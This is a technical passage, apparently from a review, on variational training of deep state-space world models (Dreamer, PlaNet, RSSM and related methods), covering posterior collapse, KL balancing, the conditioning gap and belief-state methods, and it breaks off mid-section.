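Older variational methods fitted a separate $q$ to each sequence. An inference network replaces these fits with a single function that maps any sequence to the parameters of $q$. A new sequence then needs one pass through the network instead of a new optimisation, and memory use does not grow with the number of sequences.

The structure of the exact posterior determines what inputs this network needs. By the chain rule of probability,

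$$p(z_{1:T} \mid y_{1:T}) = p(z_1 \mid y_{1:T})\prod_{t=2}^{T} p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, y_{1:T}).$$

In a state-space model, the past influences $z_t$ only through $z_{t-1}$. Once $z_{t-1}$ is known, the data $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$ add nothing, and each factor simplifies:

$$p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, y_{1:T}) = p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, y_t, \dots, y_T).$$

Inference of $z_t$ still uses later data because they are evidence about it. An analyst who knows where a ship was at noon can ignore the morning's readings when estimating its position at one o'clock, but a sighting at two o'clock still helps.

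Krishnan and colleagues built their network to match this formula. A recurrent network runs backwards from the last step to the first, so its state $g_t$ at step $t$ summarises $y_t, \dots, y_T$. A small "combiner" network then averages that summary with a transformed version of the previous latent state:

$$c_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(W z_{t-1} + b) + g_t\big).$$

From $c_t$, one further layer computes the mean of $q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, y_{t:T})$ and another the variance of each component.

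The posterior also factorises backward in time, with each latent state depending on the next one and on the data up to its own step. *Efficient Online Variational Estimation via Monte Carlo Sampling* (2026) uses this factorisation for streaming data because a new observation leaves the earlier factors unchanged.

### Past, future or both

Krishnan and colleagues first tested their inference network on a one-dimensional linear-Gaussian model, for which the Kalman smoother gives the exact posterior. They simulated 5,000 sequences of 25 steps from this model, kept it fixed and trained only the inference network. The network with the backward summary matched the smoother's accuracy, and its ELBO rose to the true log-likelihood. A network that used only past and present data, without the previous latent state, did worse.

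They then trained a deep Markov model on four collections of piano music with four different inference networks. The data at each step are 88 binary values, one for each piano key. The table shows the estimated negative log-likelihood on held-out pieces, where lower is better.

| Inputs to the inference network for $z_t$ | JSB Chorales | Nottingham | Piano | Musedata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_{t-1}$, present and future data | 6.605 | 3.136 | 8.471 | 7.280 |
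| $z_{t-1}$, past and present data | 7.020 | 3.446 | 9.375 | 8.301 |
| $z_{t-1}$, all data | 6.632 | 3.251 | 8.406 | 7.127 |
| all data, without $z_{t-1}$ | 6.701 | 3.273 | 9.188 | 8.760 |

Future data clearly helped. Adding past data to a network that already had $z_{t-1}$ and future data made little difference, as the factorisation predicts, and doubled the number of parameters. The small differences between those two networks may be due to chance, since the paper doesn't report the spread across training runs. The entry for the first network on Musedata also looks like a misprint, because its upper bound of 7.136 is below the estimate of 7.280.

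These results reflect the quality of the trained model as well as the inference. All four rows use the same generative model, so a worse inference network must have led training to worse weights. *Diffusion-Driven State Space Models* (2026) gives a general explanation, which is that the bound becomes looser when the approximate posterior omits dependencies in the true posterior. Training then favours models whose posterior the network can match over models that fit the data better.

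PlaNet's encoder nevertheless leaves out later images, because Hafner and colleagues wanted to use it while the agent is acting, when those images don't exist yet. Leaving them out can distort the trained model's uncertainty.

$q$ is still approximate even when it has the right inputs. Krishnan and colleagues' network outputs a Gaussian with a separate variance for each component, so at any given step it cannot represent two distant values as likely and the values between them as unlikely. If a recording were equally consistent with an agent's count being +2 or −2, such a network might put most of its probability near zero.

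### One training step

A training step for a deep Markov model runs as follows.

1. The computer picks a sequence from the data set, or more often a batch of them, and the backward recurrent network computes the summaries $g_T, \dots, g_1$.
2. Starting from the first step, the combiner outputs a mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ for the latent state. The computer draws $z_t$ and passes it to the combiner for the next step.
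3. The decoder turns each sampled $z_t$ into a distribution over the data, and the computer records the log-probability of the actual $y_t$.
4. The transition network predicts a distribution for $z_t$ from the sampled $z_{t-1}$, and an exact formula gives the KL divergence between the inferred and predicted distributions.
5. The computer subtracts the KL terms from the log-probabilities to get an estimate of the ELBO. Backpropagation finds how the estimate depends on every weight, and the optimiser adjusts both the generative model and the inference network.

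The difficulty lies in the random draw, because a gradient can't pass through a dice roll. The reparameterisation trick moves the randomness outside the network. The computer draws $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal distribution, which has no trainable parameters, and sets

$$z_t = \mu_t + \sigma_t\,\varepsilon.$$

The resulting sample has the right distribution and is a differentiable function of $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$. With a mean of 0.8, a standard deviation of 0.5 and $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the sample is 1.1. Raising the mean by 0.01 would raise the sample by 0.01, and raising the standard deviation by 0.01 would raise it by 0.006. Krishnan and colleagues draw a single sample path per sequence, which gives a gradient that is noisy but correct on average.

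The categorical latent variables in later Dreamer agents need a different method, because a small change in a probability either leaves a discrete sample unchanged or switches it to another category. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), which introduced DreamerV2, uses straight-through gradients. The forward pass uses the discrete sample, and the backward pass treats that sample as the vector of probabilities. This gradient is biased but easy to compute.

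For one component of the latent state, the KL formula is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_q^2} + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_p^2} + \frac{(\mu_q - \mu_p)^2}{\sigma_p^2} - 1\right),$$

where $q$ marks the inferred distribution and $p$ the predicted one. Suppose the transition model predicts a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the inference network, with the data, outputs a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.25. Then

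$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.386 + 0.25 + 0.64 - 1) = 0.638 \text{ nats}.$$

A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. About half of this penalty, 0.32 nats, comes from the shift in the mean, and the rest comes from the smaller variance. Inferring this value is worthwhile only if it raises the log-probability of the present and future data by more than 0.638 nats.

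Other training methods replace the inference network with an explicit filtering algorithm. Klushyn and colleagues use a Kalman-style smoother, as the Kalman variational autoencoder does, but without a recurrent network. Sequential Monte Carlo methods carry a set of weighted samples forward through the sequence, which is slow because the steps must run one after another. *Efficient Learning of Deep State Space Models via Importance Smoothing* (Brady, Nüsken and Li, 2026) combines sequential Monte Carlo with variational inference. Its method trained ten times faster than the fastest competing Monte Carlo method and performed at least as well as the best existing methods.

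### Posterior collapse

Training sometimes ends in posterior collapse, where the latent state carries no information about the data. The inference network outputs the same distribution as the transition model whatever the recording contains, and the KL terms fall to almost zero. The problem first became known from variational autoencoders (VAEs), which apply the same training method to single items such as images. *λ-VAE* (2026) reports that collapse happens to some degree in most practical training runs.

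The ELBO itself can favour this outcome. Suppose a model of the growls has a recurrent memory that receives every growl directly, so it can keep the net count and predict the next growl as accurately as any model can. A random latent state for the tiger's side would then not improve the reconstruction term and could only increase the KL term, so the ELBO is highest when the model leaves it unused. The model's predictions are no worse, but an onlooker can't read the tiger's side from $z_t$. This is a familiar problem in latent-variable language models whose decoders predict each word from the preceding words. According to *Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (2025), these decoders tend to ignore the latent variables unless training includes some countermeasure.

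*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a threshold for collapse in ordinary VAEs. Collapse occurs when the decoder's assumed noise variance exceeds the data's largest variance in any direction. Past that point, the decoder can model all the variation as noise. The paper concludes that collapse depends on the data and the model's settings and is not just a failure of the optimiser.

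A small KL term may even be correct. *A discrete generative model of neuronal spiking activity on microelectrode arrays* (2026) describes a model that fills in missing patches of recordings from nerve cells. The model's latent state collapsed in two fits, and the paper attributes this to the surrounding data already supplying most of the usable information. The same would apply to an agent's counter if a deterministic layer can already reproduce it from a complete recording.

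In *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability* (2026), Islam and Huber propose a different cause in RSSMs. When a single image reveals nearly everything, they argue, the encoder and decoder can fit the data with little help from the transition model, which then gets too weak a training signal. To counter this, they hid random parts of each image during training and scored the decoder only on the visible pixels. With full images at test time, the planner did better on three of four simulated control tasks and equally well on the fourth, the cartpole, where the pole can already leave the camera's view.

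The latent state can hold the wrong information even when the KL term is well above zero. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) tested an RSSM on observations that mixed a few slowly changing quantities with a much more variable distraction. If the network that had to report the slow quantities could use both $h_t$ and $z_t$, it could get them from $h_t$ while $z_t$ filled up with the distraction. Changing the latent state and watching the output is a more informative test. *Semantic Belief-State World Model for 3D Human Motion Prediction* (2026) reports a KL term that settled above zero, and finds that altering $z_t$ partway through a prediction changed the phase of the movement while the body's pose stayed plausible.

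### KL annealing and free bits

At the start of training, the decoder can't yet use the latent state, so the KL penalty may remove information from that state before the decoder learns to use it. KL annealing multiplies the KL terms by a weight that starts at or near zero and rises during training. While the weight is below one, the objective is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

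Recent evidence for annealing is mixed. *E-MoE* (2026) tracked an earlier text model whose KL term fell to about 0.14 nats per token during annealing and stayed there, close to collapse. The nerve-cell model collapsed despite annealing over the first 30 per cent of training and a final KL weight of only 0.05. Klushyn and colleagues found that fixed schedules often failed to give the intended balance in state-space models. Krishnan and colleagues, however, got better results on the piano music by raising the KL weight from 0 to 1 over 5,000 updates, but gave no figures for the comparison.

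Klushyn and colleagues propose using the reconstruction error to set the weight on the KL terms. The modeller chooses an acceptable error, and training minimises the KL terms subject to that limit. Training updates only the encoder and decoder until the model reaches the limit, then updates the transition model as well. This improved the predictions of several existing state-space models on videos of a pendulum and a simulated robot arm. However, the limit is an extra setting to choose, and one that is too strict would make the latent state encode noise.

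Free bits remove the penalty on small amounts of information. The objective replaces each KL term with $\max(\lambda, \mathrm{KL})$, which is constant below the threshold $\lambda$, so the term no longer pushes the divergence down once it is below $\lambda$. PlaNet used a threshold of 3 nats per step, and DreamerV3 (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*) uses 1 nat. If the component in the worked example were the whole latent state, its 0.638 nats would not be penalized under either threshold.

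Some versions apply the threshold to each dimension separately. This does not guarantee that every dimension stays active, although *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) says it does. The nerve-cell model had a threshold of 0.05 for each channel of its latent state, and both fits ended below it. Free bits remove the penalty on information below the threshold, but the latent state can still become inactive if the decoder gains nothing from it. The paper on the nerve-cell model points out that a higher threshold might have kept the latent state active without making it informative about the missing data.

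### KL balancing

The KL term pulls on two distributions at once. In the worked example, its gradient moves the predicted mean up from 0 and the inferred mean down from 0.8, with equal force. Early in training the prediction is poor, and dragging a well-informed estimate towards it destroys information. KL balancing, which Hafner and colleagues introduced with DreamerV2, makes the pull unequal:

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)\big).$$

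The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ makes backpropagation treat a distribution as fixed. The expression still equals the ordinary KL divergence, and only its gradients change. With the paper's setting of $\alpha = 0.8$, the pull in the example is 0.64 on the predicted mean and 0.16 on the inferred mean.

The best ratio seems to depend on the model. *DreamFormer* (2026), a world model for robot manipulation, doubled the number of categorical variables in Dreamer's latent state. This doubled the number of variables summed in each KL term, and Dreamer's fixed weights contributed to a collapse. DreamFormer switched to a schedule that weights the transition model's side about ten times as heavily as the encoder's at first, and four times as heavily later. In *MuDreamer* (2024), which does not use image reconstruction, DreamerV3's default weights slowed learning on some tasks. Removing the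 pull on the encoder sped up learning but made long training runs unstable, and a weight of 0.05 worked best.

The largest test is still in the DreamerV2 paper, which compared agents trained with and without KL balancing on 55 Atari games. Balancing improved the score on 44 games, lowered it on six and made little difference on five. The median score, on a scale where a professional player scores 1, was 1.64 with balancing and 0.84 without. DreamerV3 combines free bits with weights of 1 for the transition model and 0.1 for the encoder. When Hafner and colleagues removed its stabilising techniques one at a time on 14 tasks, this KL objective mattered most. Both experiments measured how well an agent played, so they are only indirect evidence about what the latent state contained.

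### Latent overshooting

The standard ELBO trains the transition model only on one-step predictions, each starting from a latent state that the encoder has just corrected with data. A planner instead runs the model forward for many steps without corrections. A perfect one-step model would also predict correctly over many steps, but a model of limited capacity may make small errors that build up.

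Latent overshooting, which Hafner and colleagues proposed in the PlaNet paper, adds KL terms for predictions more than one step ahead. For each distance $d$ up to a maximum $D$, the model starts from the latent state inferred at step $t-d$, applies the transition $d$ times without using new observations, and compares the result with the latent state inferred at step $t$. The objective averages these penalties over all distances. For distances above one, a stop-gradient on the inferred states lets the penalty adjust the predictions without pulling the inferred states toward them. Because the penalties compare latent states, the model does not have to generate extra images.

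Overshooting gives the transition model more to learn from, which could help compensate for the weak training signal that Islam and Huber describe. But they left it out of their RSSM, possibly because of the results in the original experiments, where it substantially improved a model with separate recurrent networks for encoding and decoding but slightly lowered the RSSM's scores. The final version of PlaNet did not use it either.

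## Does the trained model track uncertainty correctly?

PlaNet's encoder infers each latent state from past and present images, as a filter does. Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap When Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, proved that training such an encoder with the ELBO leads to a distribution that differs from the filtering posterior and is often too confident. Because training fits the encoder and the generative model together, the error also distorts the generative model.

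### The conditioning gap

Suppose an inference network receives some of the data, $C$, but not the rest, $\bar C$. For a network that filters, $C$ is the data up to the present and $\bar C$ is everything later. Two recordings that agree on $C$ then get the same approximate posterior, even if their later data point to different latent states. The exact posterior for each recording, $p(z \mid C, \bar C)$, uses all the data. The ELBO falls short of the log-likelihood by the KL divergence from $q$ to this full posterior, so the best shared $q$ minimises the average divergence over the missing data:

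$$\mathbb{E}_{\bar C \mid C}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid C)\,\|\,p(z \mid C, \bar C)\big)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log q(z \mid C)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\bar C \mid C}\log p(z \mid C, \bar C)\Big].$$

The last term averages logarithms of probabilities, and the minimum is therefore at

$$q^*(z \mid C) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\bar C \mid C}\log p(z \mid C, \bar C)\Big).$$

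This is a geometric average of the full posteriors, rescaled to sum to one. The filtering posterior is their ordinary average, or mixture, $p(z \mid C) = \mathbb{E}_{\bar C \mid C}\,p(z \mid C, \bar C)$. A latent value stays plausible in the mixture if some likely continuation of the data supports it. In the geometric average, one continuation that nearly rules the value out can push its probability close to zero, which Bayer and colleagues compare to a veto.

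The tiger problem illustrates the size of the error. Suppose a recording contains two growls, the first from the left, and the network has to infer the tiger's side from that first growl. The filtering posterior gives "left" a probability of 0.85. The second growl comes from the left with probability 0.745, which raises the full posterior to 0.97. Otherwise it comes from the right, which lowers the full posterior to 0.50. The ordinary average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.85, which matches the filtering posterior. The geometric average, which averages the log-odds, is 0.93. If ten more growls follow instead of one, the best shared answer after the first growl is above 0.9999, even though the network still has only that growl as evidence.

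A bigger network would not help, because 0.93 is the exact optimum of the objective. A more flexible family of distributions would not help either. Suppose later data will show that an agent's count is either +2 or −2, with equal probability, and that each full posterior is a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5. The filtering posterior has two peaks, but the geometric average of the full posteriors is a single Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5 centred at zero, four standard deviations from either possible count.

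Bayer and colleagues use the term "conditioning gap" for the divergence that remains at the optimum. The gap is zero only if the missing data contain no further information about the latent state.

### A latent state that training leaves unused

The same paper includes an example simple enough to solve by hand. The latent state $z$ has a standard normal prior, and the model generates each data point as $x \sim \mathcal{N}(az,\, 0.1)$, where 0.1 is the variance. The data have mean 0 and variance 1. Since the model gives $x$ a variance of $a^2 + 0.1$, it fits the data perfectly at $a = \sqrt{0.9}$, about 0.95.

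Now let the inference network receive nothing at all, so that one distribution $q(z) = \mathcal{N}(\mu, s^2)$ has to serve every data point. Averaged over the data, the ELBO is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\tfrac12\log(0.2\pi) - 5\big(1 + a^2(\mu^2 + s^2)\big) - \tfrac12\big(\mu^2 + s^2 - 1 - \log s^2\big).$$

The second term is the expected squared error divided by twice the noise variance, and the third is the KL divergence from the prior. Setting the derivatives with respect to $\mu$ and $s^2$ to zero gives

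$$\mu = 0, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{1 + 10a^2}.$$

With these values, the bound becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(a) = -\tfrac12\log(0.2\pi) - 5 - \tfrac12\log(1 + 10a^2).$$

Only the last term depends on $a$, and it is highest at $a = 0$. Training would therefore remove the dependence between $z$ and $x$, which is another way posterior collapse can happen.

| | Average log-likelihood | Highest ELBO |
|---|---|---|
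| $a = 0$, latent state unused | −4.77 | −4.77 |
| $a = \sqrt{0.9}$, correct model | −1.42 | −5.92 |

The correct model is better by 3.35 nats but scores 1.15 nats lower on the objective. At $a = 0$ the bound is exact because the latent state has no effect, so there is nothing to infer.

Bayer and colleagues give the variance of the shared posterior as $1/(1 + 100a^2)$, which treats 0.1 as a standard deviation. Their other formulas treat it as a variance, which would make the correct expression $1/(1 + 10a^2)$. They also describe the shared posterior as much narrower than the full posterior for a given $x$, but under the corrected formula the two are equally wide. The shared posterior is still overconfident, because at $a = \sqrt{0.9}$ its variance is 0.1, while the correct variance without seeing $x$ is the prior's variance of 1.

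### Drones, digits and traffic

Bayer and colleagues tested the effect on three data sets, which they chose because the observations are incomplete or the dynamics are random. The first contains the positions of a drone in flight, without its orientation. The second contains handwritten digits, which the model receives one row of pixels at a time from the top, so similar first rows may belong to a 3, 8, 9 or 0. The third records the average speed of cars at one point on a motorway near Seattle, where jams can form suddenly.

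The experiment compared networks that receive the whole sequence with networks that receive only past and present data. A third version also gets a "sneak peek" at the first seven steps when it infers the initial latent state. The table gives the ELBO on test data (higher is better).

| Data available to the inference network | Drone | Digits | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past and present | – | −98.99 | −2.97 |
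| Past and present, with a sneak peek | 2.13 | – | −2.75 |
| Whole sequence | 2.41 | −88.45 | −2.78 |

A lower ELBO does not prove that the generative model is worse, because a poor inference network also lowers the bound. To estimate the latent state for the drone and traffic predictions, the researchers therefore replaced the inference networks with a particle filter, which represents the filtering posterior by a set of weighted samples. In almost all cases, the model trained on whole sequences gave predictions of the drone's final position that were more concentrated around the truth. For the digits, a classifier labelled 10,000 generated images from each model. The model trained on whole sequences produced most digits about equally often, as in the data, while the other model matched the data's frequencies only for 1 and 3.

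The traffic results suggest that a sneak peek can be enough, but a difference of 0.03 means little when each entry comes from the best model in a search over settings.

The gap disappears when later data add nothing to what is known about the current latent state. This happens if the transition is deterministic, because the previous latent state then determines the current one, or if the current observation reveals the latent state. Bayer and colleagues suspect that standard benchmarks over-represent such cases, since many simulated control tasks have deterministic dynamics. This might be why several earlier studies found almost no benefit from later data.

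However, a deterministic transition doesn't remove uncertainty at the first step. The tiger never moves, but the network still has to choose a side after one growl. An agent's counter can also be uncertain. Its later values can be computed exactly if the recording contains every growl and the starting value is known. If the growls are missing, the agent's later actions are evidence about its earlier counts, and a network without access to those actions will have a conditioning gap.

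### How hamsters turn into cats

In *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Becker and Neumann (2022) examine how inferring states only from past data affects an RSSM's transition model. In their example, a person holding a box tells you there is a hamster inside. You believe them until the box opens and a cat jumps out, and then you conclude that they lied. A model trained with the RSSM objective cannot revise its estimate of the earlier state, so it learns that hamsters can turn into cats.

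The tiger problem gives a numerical example of the same effect. Suppose each recording contains two growls, the accuracy of hearing is fixed at 0.85, and the model learns the probability that the tiger changes sides between growls. The true value is zero, and training would find it if the inference network received both growls. If the network has to infer the first latent state from the first growl alone, the ELBO is highest when the probability of changing sides is about 0.22. The trained model then assigns probability 0.64 to hearing both growls from the same side, but the true probability is 0.745.

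Becker and Neumann's test used a linear-Gaussian system with a four-dimensional latent state that oscillates and slowly dies down. The true transition variance was 0.01 and the true observation variance was 0.025. They learned the transition matrix and transition variance from 1,000 sequences of 50 steps and fixed everything else at its true value.

Training with an objective that allows smoothing recovered the true variance of 0.01. Training with the RSSM objective produced a much larger variance and about ten times the error in the transition matrix. It also estimated the latent states less accurately than an exact filter, even though the filter doesn't use future data either. Replacing the exact Kalman smoother with a neural network made no difference, so the errors must come from the objective. The results barely varied over ten runs.

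The test left out the RSSM's recurrent state, $h_t$, so the size of the error may differ in a complete RSSM. A complete RSSM still has the same restriction, because $h_t$ is computed only from earlier samples and actions.

Overconfident inference helps cause an overly noisy transition model, even though the two may look like opposite errors. When the network is too confident in its estimate of the latent state, a later observation that conflicts with the estimate looks like a sudden change in that state, and the transition model learns to expect such changes.

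### Why a wrong model can still act well

RSSMs work well in reinforcement learning even though they overestimate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness and hidden facts in the system itself. Becker and Neumann argue that this error is part of why they work well. A learning agent keeps reaching situations that its model has never encountered, and confident predictions there can steer it away from good actions. Many other methods guard against this by representing epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little training data. RSSMs don't represent epistemic uncertainty, but overestimating aleatoric uncertainty may partly make up for that.

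To test whether the overestimated noise is useful, the researchers tried to remove it by giving the RSSM a second recurrent network that runs backwards over the images, so that training could use future data. The agent's scores fell on all six tasks with PlaNet and all eight with Dreamer. On the cup-catching task, PlaNet's average score dropped from 783 to 233.

That result has another possible explanation. When the agent is acting, there are no future images, so the backward network receives only the current one. This mismatch with its training inputs could lower the scores even if the noise had no benefit.

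Becker and Neumann's replacement model, the variational recurrent Kalman network (VRKN), provides a better test. An encoder turns each image into a vector and an estimate of how reliable that vector is, and a Kalman update combines both with the prediction. A neural network predicts the next latent state by outputting a linear transition that depends on the current estimate and the action. Because the equations are linear and Gaussian at each step, a standard backward pass can smooth the estimates without extra parameters. Training uses the smoothed estimates and the acting agent uses the filtered ones, both from the same equations. All 230 components of the latent state are random, with no separate recurrent part.

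The VRKN represents epistemic uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off some of the transition network's units so that repeated predictions differ. Dreamer agents with a VRKN averaged 715 points on the eight standard tasks with dropout and 524 without it, compared with 695 for the RSSM. This supports the view that a model with accurate inference needs separate protection against overconfidence. However, dropout did not help the smoothing RSSM, so it is not sufficient on its own.

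The VRKN's advantage appeared when Becker and Neumann made the observations worse. The table shows the mean final scores of Dreamer agents, averaged over eight tasks in the first row and four in the others.

| Setting | RSSM | VRKN |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 695 | 715 |
| Moving discs hide parts of the image | 510 | 557 |
| Moving walls hide parts of the image | 685 | 752 |
| An image only every four to eight steps | 397 | 543 |
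| The same, with noise added to the actions | 295 | 497 |
| Rare images, but readings from the robot's own sensors at every step | 637 | 738 |
| The same, with noise added to the actions | 487 | 653 |

The biggest relative gain came when images were rare and actions were noisy. When an image arrives after several steps without one, a smoother can spread the prediction error over all those steps, while the RSSM has to attribute it to the last transition. In one sequence where a wall hid everything at the start, the RSSM's reconstructions showed movement that no image supported, while the VRKN's hardly changed.

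Rewards are a rough guide to whether the VRKN's probabilities are right. Becker and Neumann note that much better reconstructions sometimes raised reward only slightly. The model also had unrealistic help in the disc and wall tests, because training used only the visible pixels.

### Uncertainty in the previous sample

A second fault affects even an inference network that receives the right data. In most deep state-space models, the network infers $z_t$ from the data and a sample of $z_{t-1}$. Gregor, Papamakarios and colleagues (2018) point out in *Temporal Difference Variational Auto-Encoder* that some of the uncertainty about $z_t$ may then have "leaked" into that sample.

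In the tiger problem, suppose the network samples "left" as the tiger's side after the first growl. Since the tiger doesn't move, the inferred distribution at the next step puts all its probability on "left", whatever the second growl was. Another pass over the same recording might sample "right" and be just as certain. A single pass therefore understates the model's uncertainty, which appears only in how often each side comes up over many passes, each resampling the whole path.

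Gregor and colleagues wanted a model that summarises everything it has received in a code without any sampling. In their model, the TD-VAE, a recurrent network computes a code $\beta_t$ from the observations up to step $t$, and a second network turns the code into a filtering distribution, $p_F(z_t \mid \beta_t)$. Training maximises the average of

$$\log p(y_t \mid z_t) + \log p_F(z_{t-1} \mid \beta_{t-1}) + \log p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}) - \log p_F(z_t \mid \beta_t) - \log q(z_{t-1} \mid z_t, \beta_{t-1}, \beta_t).$$

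The computer first draws $z_t$ from the current filtering distribution, then draws $z_{t-1}$ from $q$, which estimates the previous latent state with hindsight. The third term trains the transition model on this pair. The second and fifth terms together penalise any difference between the hindsight estimate and the filtering distribution one step earlier, which trains each filtering distribution using the next one.

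This objective also avoids the conditioning gap, because it scores the prediction of one observation from those before it, which doesn't involve data after step $t$. But it uses the model's own filtering distribution at step $t-1$, where the exact bound would need the true one.

The researchers compared three models on a simplified Pac-Man game in which the player sees only a five-by-five-square window, so the model has to track where the food and the ghost might be. The figures are estimated negative log-likelihoods on test sequences, where lower is better.

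| Model | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Infers $z_t$ from the code and a sample of $z_{t-1}$ | 0.096 |
| Infers $z_t$ from the code alone | 0.168 |
| TD-VAE | 0.055 |

In the second model, the code also determines the whole inferred distribution, yet that model did worst. Removing the sample from the inference network's inputs therefore damages the model on its own, and the change of objective makes the code useful.

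In a second experiment, with images from a three-dimensional maze, Gregor and colleagues drew three latent states from the same code. All three decoded to roughly the same current image, but each led to a different future. The code evidently covered several possibilities, but the researchers show this only in pictures and don't measure whether it gave them the right probabilities.

### Two rival hypotheses

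A Gaussian also cannot represent two competing hypotheses at a single step, because it has only one peak. A model with Gaussian transitions can do somewhat better over several steps, because different samples can follow different paths. Later Dreamer agents reduce the problem by using categorical variables.

Chen, Mu and colleagues (2022), in *Flow-based Recurrent Belief State Learning for POMDPs*, kept continuous latent states but replaced the Gaussian. Their model, FORBES, uses normalising flows. It draws a sample $z_0$ from a Gaussian and passes it through a series of $K$ invertible functions, each of which bends or stretches the distribution. Because the functions are invertible, the density of the result has an exact formula:

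$$\log p(z_K) = \log p(z_0) - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial z_{k-1}}\right|.$$

The determinant measures how much each function $f_k$ expands the space around the sample, and expansion lowers the density. With enough functions, this kind of flow can approximate any continuous distribution.

Chen and colleagues tested FORBES on handwritten digits that appear one pixel at a time. Given 15 images of an unfinished digit, the models had to predict how it would continue. From the beginning of a 7, FORBES drew some clear 7s and some clear 3s, since the two digits start similarly. A Gaussian RSSM drew blurred mixtures of several digits. FORBES also reached a higher ELBO on new digits and scored higher than Dreamer on most of the simulated control tasks. FORBES plans with four imagined futures and Dreamer with one, but giving Dreamer four brought no consistent improvement,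 so the number of futures does not account for the difference.

Chen and colleagues also present a theorem that a flexible enough flow closes the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood. The theorem compares the network's output with a posterior that uses only past and present data. The exact posterior also depends on later data, as Becker and Neumann's derivation shows. A flow can therefore remove the error from assuming a Gaussian shape, but not the error from leaving out later data (the conditioning gap).

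Particle filters can also keep rival hypotheses apart, with some samples following one hypothesis and others following the second. In *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models*, Wong (2026) added particles to a version of Dreamer with Gaussian latent variables. The agent has to escape three predators in a simple game, and a predator that comes close switches at random between chasing the agent and cutting off its path. The agent imagines several futures in parallel from each starting point instead of one.

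With two particles, the average score over five runs was −8.79, compared with −9.21 for the best version without particles (zero would be perfect). The score improved by 4.5 per cent, and the variance between runs was 28 per cent lower. But the difference between the averages is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, so the gain may be partly luck. Four particles gave −9.43. A fuller version, which also discarded unpromising futures, scored −26.84 at best. Wong attributes this mainly to errors in the network that estimates how good each future is.

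The agent in this game sees everything except the predators' next choice. The experiment therefore tests whether the model can predict two possible futures, not whether particles would help it track a hidden state. It also compares the particles only with a Gaussian Dreamer, and DreamerV3's categorical variables might have modeled the predators' two strategies just as well.

### A learned update with a guarantee

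None of these methods comes with a proof that the learned probabilities are good enough for choosing actions. *The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues, 2023) provides such a proof, assuming the true world state is available during training. A simulator can usually supply that state, and a laboratory robot might get it from extra sensors. The agent no longer needs the true state after training.

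The method first learns a simplified model of the environment, with its own latent states, transitions and rewards. Bayes' rule defines the exact belief update in this model, but computing it would require integrating over all latent states. A second network therefore learns to approximate the update, and a normalising flow lets its output have several peaks. The agent's policy receives the parameters of the resulting distribution. Rewards do not influence the update network, which learns only to match Bayes' rule.

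The guarantee concerns value, meaning the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from a given point. Averaged over the histories that the agent encounters, the difference between the value in the real surroundings and the value in the learned model is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[L_R + L_R^{\varphi} + R^* L_\tau + \frac{\gamma R^*}{1-\gamma}\big(L_P + L_P^{\varphi} + L_\tau + L_O\big)\right].$$

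Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $R^*$ is the largest reward in the learned model. $L_R$, $L_P$ and $L_O$ measure the learned model's errors in rewards, transitions and observations. $L_\tau$ is the Wasserstein distance between the learned and exact updates, the smallest average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The terms marked $\varphi$ measure the error from drawing latent states from the learned belief when the true one is available. If every loss is zero, the two values are equal.

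The bound can be very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a transition error $L_P$ of 0.01, it allows a difference of $99R^*$, when no policy can earn more than $100R^*$. The training procedure also minimises a KL divergence instead of the Wasserstein distance, because the latter is hard to optimise. A small KL divergence implies a small Wasserstein distance only in the limit where the latent states become discrete.

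A second theorem states that two histories with similar learned beliefs have similar values under the best policy. Its error term grows as a history becomes rarer, so the theorem guarantees little about unusual situations.

Avalos and colleagues compared their agent with an ordinary recurrent agent and with DVRL, an earlier agent that uses a particle filter, in five runs each. In one task, the agent sees a playing card at every step and must name the suit of the card it saw eight steps earlier. Only the new agent learned to do this to any real extent. It also scored highest in a version of Space Invaders that hides which direction the aliens are moving. In a pole-balancing task with velocities hidden, the ordinary recurrent agent learned faster, but the new agent eventually caught up.

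## How is the model fitted to an agent instead of its surroundings?

The models so far are fitted to observations such as images, growls and blood tests. To model an agent instead, the onlooker fits the model to the agent's recorded actions and treats the observations as inputs. The latent state then stands for the agent's memory, and the model no longer has to predict what the agent will observe next.

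### The agent's half of the likelihood

Suppose the recording contains everything the agent observed and everything it did. At each step the agent draws a new memory state and then an action:

$$m_t \sim p_\theta(m_t \mid m_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid m_t).$$

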